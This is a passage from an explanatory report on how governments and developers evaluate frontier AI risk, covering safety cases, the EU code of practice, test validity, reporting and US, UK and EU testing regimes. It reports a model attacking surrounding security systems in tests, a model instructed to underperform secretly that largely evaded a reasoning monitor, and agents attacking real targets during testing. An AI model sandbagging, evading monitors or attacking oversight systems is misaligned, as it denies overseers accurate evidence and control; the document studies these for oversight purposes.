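A sum in euros looks like a measurement, but much of it is opinion. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their experts' estimates varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the method's estimates are least certain for the most capable models, which worry governments most.

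Defenders of the method reply that people who decide without numbers still make assumptions, and that written estimates let experts find exactly where they disagree. Other industries have also had to rely on such judgements. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert estimates to assess the risk of power plants.

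A government could also set its threshold in terms of risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes doing this with Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities in which new evidence about one part changes the estimates for the others. For instance, a better result by an AI model in a cyber range would raise the estimated chance that an intruder reaches the important computers, and therefore the expected loss.

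In the invented case, an expected loss of €60 million a year corresponds to a success rate of 6%. If that is the most the ministry will tolerate, and every rate from 2% to 12% is equally likely, there is a 60% chance that the true rate is above the limit. The ministry can't determine from this estimate whether the model exceeds the limit, but it can see how likely it is that doing nothing would be a mistake. The method is more convincing for deciding which number to find out next than for judging a model.

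### Safety cases

A developer working to a threshold can carry on until a test shows danger. A safety case instead requires the developer to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage AI companies to write and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

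*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes several kinds of argument a developer can make. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the model can't cause a given harm. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but claims that safeguards would prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model wouldn't cause the harm even though it could.

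For the ransom case, an inability argument might start from the claim that the model does not materially help small criminal groups to extort companies. Three further claims would support it:

- such groups usually fail because they can't move through a network;
- the model can't do this for them;
- the tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

The argument fails if any of the three claims is false, so even a poor choice of prompt, which might look like a technical detail, can undermine the conclusion.

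The developer of a model like Astra can't argue that the model is unable to carry out serious cyber attacks, so its case for safety has to rely on control and trustworthiness. Some of OpenAI's evidence supports such a case. The company built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

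OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning text caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming. This leaves some doubt about the company's judgement that Astra is below the Critical level in biology, because that judgement depends on low scores. However, Astra was told to hide its mistakes, so this result is not evidence that it does so unprompted.

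Engineers use the term "paper safety" when a company that wants to release a product collects evidence for a conclusion it has already reached, and the safety case becomes a rubber stamp. Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for AI could end up this way. Many concentrate on the moment of release and argue, in effect, that the model is safe because the testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights are only one part of the argument for their safety.

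They also criticise UK AISI's template for cyber risks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) presents this template as a way to organise evidence and claims. At one point, the template goes straight from evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyber attack, without an argument to explain why the evidence is enough. This omission is serious because the argument connects a test score to a risk.

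Their remedy is to start the safety case when development starts and revise it until the developer retires the model. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. In September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to document safety before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI expects them to be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

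*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) identifies a problem that a longer and more careful document may not solve. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which people will use it. Both steps are hard when the system is a highly capable AI. If an agent installs new software and recruits other agents, it is unclear whether the software and the other agents are part of the system. Engineers also usually concentrate on intended use, whereas the ministry is worried about use by criminals.

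A developer can partly answer this by making a narrower claim, for example that one version of a model, with named tools and live monitoring, is safe enough for verified customers over the next six months. Such a claim can be checked, but the ministry would learn nothing from it about a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer of that model controls neither the tools used with it nor who uses it.

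### The European procedure

The EU's code of practice combines all three approaches. It has thresholds, which it calls tiers, estimates of risk, and a written justification that resembles a safety case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full assessment in four steps, which a company must complete at least before it puts a model on the market:

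1. Identify the risks. The company takes the four that the code specifies, looks for others and writes scenarios for each.
2. Analyse each risk. It gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a grid of likelihood against impact, or a probability distribution.
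3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, one by one and together.
4. If they are not, add safeguards or restrict the model, and start again from the first step.

For the third step, the company defines measurable tiers of capability in advance, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed some of its ability, or users get round the safeguards.

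Suppose a developer promises to add stronger safeguards once a model can take over a cyber range in half of all runs. Its new model succeeds in 40%. But a better scaffold raised the previous model's score by 15 points in the months after release. To allow for a similar gain, the developer should treat the new score as 55% and add the safeguards now.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires companies to use test methods at least as good as the state of the art. They must examine what a model can do, how it tends to behave, what its tools and access allow, and what effects it has. They must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from a fully elicited model. For each relevant test, they must give the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that its staff can form their own view. Independent outsiders must also test the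 model, unless it is similarly safe to one that already complies or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

Despite this detail, the code does not set an acceptable level of risk. Each company writes its own risk tiers and criteria, so two companies could follow every step and still accept different levels of risk. The code limits this freedom by requiring companies to justify their criteria and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The second requirement may be more useful, because it gives the AI Office something specific to look for. For example, a company might write that its justification holds as long as nobody finds a jailbreak that works on most requests.

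### How far a test result travels

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. Institutes often test a model alone, which threatens external validity because people use a whole system. The system's filters and monitoring may make it safer than the model. OpenAI warns that its 56% result for GPT-5.6 Sol describes the model without its cyber safeguards, not normal use.

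A system built around a model can also be more dangerous than the model alone. In the attacks on the browser and the operating system, Astra ran with reasoning effort set very high, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The European code covers models rather than systems, but companies following it must consider the software that others may build around a model and the computing power they may give it.

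Test results can also mislead when a simulated target has weaker defences than the real one. The browser attack shows how testers can deal with this. After Astra's first success, the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They then had the model adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. This gave them strong evidence about a product that people use, rather than a doubtful finding.

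Most network attacks cannot be tested under real conditions, since nobody can run an attacking agent against a working hospital. The ministry's model took over an undefended range in 60% of runs. If a real security team would stop one in four of the attacks that succeeded there, the rate on real networks would be 45%. If it would stop three in four, the rate would be 15%. Results from the range do not show which is closer, so the ministry's conclusion depends at least as much on the share of attacks a security team would stop, which was not measured, as on the 60% figure.

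In biology, testers can't attempt the dangerous task itself, so they use safer stand-ins. In one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level, a model must predict how well the surface proteins of three bat coronaviruses let harmless test viruses into the cells of various mammals. Astra scored 0.42 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45, both below the threshold of 0.75. OpenAI acknowledges that the task is less threatening than the problem it stands for, and that it set the threshold partly through internal discussions and a survey of 14 experts. If designing a dangerous virus requires this kind of prediction, a low score is fairly reassuring, provided the model performed as well as it could.

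### Evidence from use

A model's behaviour in use can show where a forecast went wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for a long time. When a few staff began to use it, it failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began to monitor whole runs. It then restored limited access.

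Companies that sign the European code must keep collecting such evidence after release. The code suggests methods such as user reports, rewards for people who find faults, and searches of known malware and public forums for signs of misuse. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an older one.

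In the example of 20 ransom attacks a year, suppose the ministry considers success rates of 2%, 5% and 12% equally likely when the model is released. The expected loss is then about €63 million a year. The table shows how the first year's attacks would change this estimate.

| Successful attacks in the first year | Chance if the rate is 2% | Chance if it is 5% | Chance if it is 12% | New expected yearly loss |
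|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 36% | 8% | €37 million |
| Three | 0.6% | 6% | 22% | €103 million |

A year with no successes would make the highest rate unlikely, and three successes would make the lowest rate very unlikely. Either result would reduce the ministry's uncertainty more cheaply than a large uplift trial, but three successes would mean that victims had lost €150 million.

Real counts are harder to interpret because companies may hide attacks to protect their reputation, and police often can't tell whether the attackers used AI. If half the victims stay silent, a year with three successful attacks may look like a year with one or two. A low count may also mean that criminals haven't yet learned to use the model, like some of the novices in the laboratory trial. An insurer's claims data or the developer's logs would help to distinguish between these explanations.

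This kind of correction suits harms that are frequent and survivable. Governments cannot wait for a pathogen to be released before making corrections, and once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot monitor how it is used or withdraw it. Monitoring after release can also start too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a developer that monitored its models only after release would have missed the attack.

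## Reporting results, and what governments do with them

Once the ministry has judged the risk from its model, it has to report its findings to people who did not run the tests. A minister may read only one page, hospital IT staff will look for what to change, and another country's institute may want to repeat the work. Network members agree on much of what a report should contain, but not on how much of it governments should publish.

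### What a usable report contains

A report should state its purpose first, then describe each evaluation separately, including how the testers set up the model. If the ministry's model took over the simulated network in 60% of runs and scored 90% on a set of computer security questions, an average of 75% would describe neither result.

The Network also agreed that methods should be replicable and, according to UK AISI, that evaluators should give their reasons and doubts whenever they use a result to support a claim about the real world. Reports should state the main findings in plain language but keep the technical detail.

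The sentence "The model scored 60% on our cyber range" would fail this last requirement. The ministry could instead write: "With its safeguards off, the model took over a simulated company network in about six of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and we do not know how often a real security team would have stopped it." This version is longer, but a minister who reads nothing else will know the two conditions that matter most.

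The members think report templates help but could not agree on how flexible these should be. With a rigid template, readers can easily see when the token budget is missing. But a template designed for question sets has no box for the number of volunteers who dropped out of an uplift trial. One compromise would be a fixed first page for every report, with the purpose, model version, state of the safeguards, main result and known faults, followed by a different form for each type of test.

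### CAISI's report on GLM-5.2

CAISI's 21-page report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 meets most of these requirements.

| Item | What a reader needs | What CAISI gives |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question and the decision it serves | A comparison with American and Chinese models, but no decision |
| Separate evaluations | A description and a score for each | Nine capability benchmarks, each with both |
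| Elicitation | Version, settings, prompts and safeguards | All four, including a special prompt for mathematics |
| Uncertainty | A range and what it means | Ranges for nearly every score, but of two kinds |
| Known faults | Anything likely to distort a score | A warning about one software benchmark and a mark on one estimated score |
| Headline | A finding that a non-specialist can follow | GLM-5.2 is about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older |

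CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from the model's developer, Z.ai, and notes that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The best models are within a few points of each other on these tests, so the prompt could change their ranking. It is unclear from the note whether the American models got the same prompt.

The ranges are easier to misread, because the report gives some as 95% confidence intervals and others as standard errors. The report lists GPT-5.5's score on 30 mathematics problems as 100.0 ± 0.0. Even if the model solved all 30 every time, its true success rate on similar problems could be as low as about 88%.

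CAISI also compares its results with Z.ai's own claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own software test. PortBench is private, so outsiders cannot work out who is right. The other eight capability benchmarks are public, but CAISI's hijacking test and its two sets of harmful requests are also private. CAISI states how many requests are in the cyber set but does not give a number of questions when it describes the biology set.

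A version history would also help. The report is dated 8 July 2026 but includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI must have edited it after 8 July. Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, the test on browser flaws, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's own report. The difference doesn't change any conclusions, but readers can't tell whether the testers changed the set-up or just reran the test.

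### What to publish and what to hold back

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a report secret. The transcript of a successful attack on a widely used browser is close to a set of instructions for attackers. Published questions leak into training data and spoil the test. Developers may also refuse to hand over an unreleased model unless the government protects their trade secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies that join the American testing scheme may face probing questions about their models' design and training data. It also warns that a government that collects these details becomes a target for thieves.

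Outsiders can find mistakes only in work they can see. In the Network's first joint test, the institutes traced the error in Singapore's mathematics score only after they had shared their work. Publication also helps people choosing a model. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) told the White House in June that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe ones.

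According to UK AISI, the tension is probably weaker for abilities that worry nobody, such as those that public benchmarks measure. It also depends on which part of the work is secret. The arguments about attackers and leaked questions apply to attack programs and test items, but much less to rules such as which agency decides, how long it may take and what level of ability counts as dangerous. For example, publishing a rule that defines a dangerous model as one that can take over a well-defended network unaided doesn't teach criminals how to hack.

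A government that works with developers usually has to tell them how their models did, so keeping the exact threshold secret mainly hides it from everyone else. This weakens an argument officials could make for secrecy, that a developer who knows the threshold will tune its model to stay just below it.

### The American framework of 2026

The United States faced this problem in practice after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had remarkable hacking abilities. Under its new director, Chris Fall, CAISI expanded its agreements with developers in May. His predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, had lost the job after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

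On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models meet it. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only advises on this work.

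The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Developers can also help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of that report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, adds that CAISI was expected to continue testing internally. Some officials thought CAISI was already doing work that the order gave to a new group.

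On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them. On 26 June, the department let the company supply Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*. Both models were available again on 1 July.

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to limit the release. On 26 June, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

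The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records. By mid-September it had received 132 pages, with almost everything of substance blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group's lead lawyer told Marcus that such secrecy invites corruption and avoidable mistakes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group. The framework was still unpublished in early November.

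### What CAISI went on publishing

CAISI's reports on Chinese models continued despite the reported pause. NIST's list of the centre's news includes the assessment of GLM-5.2, the assessment of Kimi K3 conducted jointly with the UK, and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. It includes no assessment of a new American model from the same months. By early December, the newest items were guidance on measuring uplift and on responding to incidents. They use the centre's new name, which probably comes from a September executive order that Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

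American models appear in these reports as points of comparison. In the public report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench with its outer filters off, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. CAISI published this measurement of an American model's attack skills while other agencies were building a classified test of the same kind of ability. This suggests that the limits on publication depended less on whether the information was hazardous than on whose model the report was about.

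A more innocent explanation is that CAISI needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download, whereas developers may expect discretion about models they hand over before release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. Whatever the reason, an American hospital can learn more from its government about the weaknesses of a Chinese model than about those of the American model it is more likely to use.

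### British reports and European powers

Some of that information comes from UK AISI, which has no legal power over developers but publishes detailed findings about their models, such as its results from running three OpenAI models on the Zero Energy range. It also published an account of its own failure when agents in its tests attacked real people. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers, but much of the evidence it sees comes from company reports that the public may never read in full.

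| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Commission can require it |
| Power over a release | None under the June order, but the government used export controls | None for UK AISI | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Government findings on particular models | Mostly on Chinese models since June 2026 | On American and Chinese models | Company reports go to the AI Office |

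Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and have independent experts evaluate a model. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026, so any record of fines or forced evaluations covers at most four months, which is too short to show whether it would use its strongest powers against a large American developer. The powers may already have some effect, because a company that writes a careless assessment now has to consider that officials could ask for the model and check.

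The British arrangement produces more public evidence, but it depends on developers' goodwill. A developer that dislikes a report can refuse to share its next model. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), nobody outside government knows whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to many of the models it most needs to test.

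### Whether the voluntary scheme is a licence

The administration argues for a voluntary scheme on the grounds that the United States leads in AI because it has refused to burden developers with rules. It also argues that officials can act faster by agreement than by legislation, and that the NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian regulator. On this view, developers get help finding weaknesses before criminals do, and the government gets early warning without slowing the industry.

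Critics answer that the scheme is not voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, notes that the government removed two models from the market ten days after the president disclaimed any licensing requirement, and that OpenAI accepted limits on its own launch two weeks after that. Conner acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that officials can decide in secret who gets a model and when. They could, for example, give one political party's committee early access before an election and deny it to the other.

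Conner wants Congress to give the executive a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible override by Congress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the scheme a de facto licensing regime. Stratfor is concerned that limits on American releases could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

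The evidence for the critics' claim is one forced withdrawal and one launch that a company limited on request. The withdrawal relied on export controls, and neither case used a power from the June order. Two cases are little evidence of a system. But a company needs only a few examples to conclude that refusing a request is dangerous, and the GPT-5.6 launch involved a preview for officials, a restriction and an approval, as one would expect with a licence. Unlike under an ordinary licence, however, developers have no published criteria and no way to appeal.

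Other critics think the scheme is too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approves of its structure but would have made it mandatory. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer may decline to take part in a voluntary scheme, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the danger. After the summer's attacks by AI agents, the legal research group LawAI argued that voluntary reports from companies had not been enough, and called for mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate.

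These criticisms can both be true. The government can put strong pressure on a company it has singled out and still have no reliable way to learn about a dangerous model made by a company it has overlooked. A published, mandatory test would help with both problems, but it would also bring the delays and paperwork the administration wants to avoid.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a smaller change that keeps the tests classified. The NSA's director now both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Under the proposal, government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would serve as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff who know the field, and their contracts limit work for others, so they do not depend on developers for funding. Federal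 agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, which are not yet public.

This would be an improvement, but it would solve only part of the problem. The centres would be independent of the developers, but a main source of their income would still be the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so an assessor might hesitate to tell its sponsor that the classified test is badly designed. The public would also have to trust the assessors, unless the assessors could publish at least a summary of their findings.

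### Independence when the developer controls access

For its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so the developer, Z.ai, could not watch the tests, change the model partway through or withdraw it. To test closed American models, CAISI sends questions to the company's cloud service and relies on the company to switch off the outer filters. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights, and the limits on those tests show how much independent access matters.

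An institute that depends on developers for access to their models can give the public a distorted picture even if everything it publishes is true. Suppose it tests ten models, finds serious weaknesses in four, and needs each developer's consent to publish. If the developers of those four refuse, the public sees only the six favorable reports. Outsiders can read only a few of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations.

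A public register would reduce this problem. The institute would list each test when it begins, so people would notice if a report was missing. It could delay the entry for an unreleased model until launch. Access agreements could also give the developer a fixed time to point out factual errors and hazardous details, but no veto over the findings. Access terms matter in investigations too, as the limits on the outside inquiry into OpenAI's agents showed.

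An institute also needs some distance from its own government. According to NIST, CAISI is meant to be industry's main point of contact in Washington. Its job is also both to test American AI and to promote it abroad. A finding that a leading American model is unsafe would be unwelcome to the developer that provides access and to the officials who control the centre's budget and publications. A legal right of access, like the Commission's, would prevent the developer from withholding access. The centre's director can lose the job within days, so protecting the centre from the officials would require a fixed term for the director, along with a duty to publish that the White House cannot suspend.
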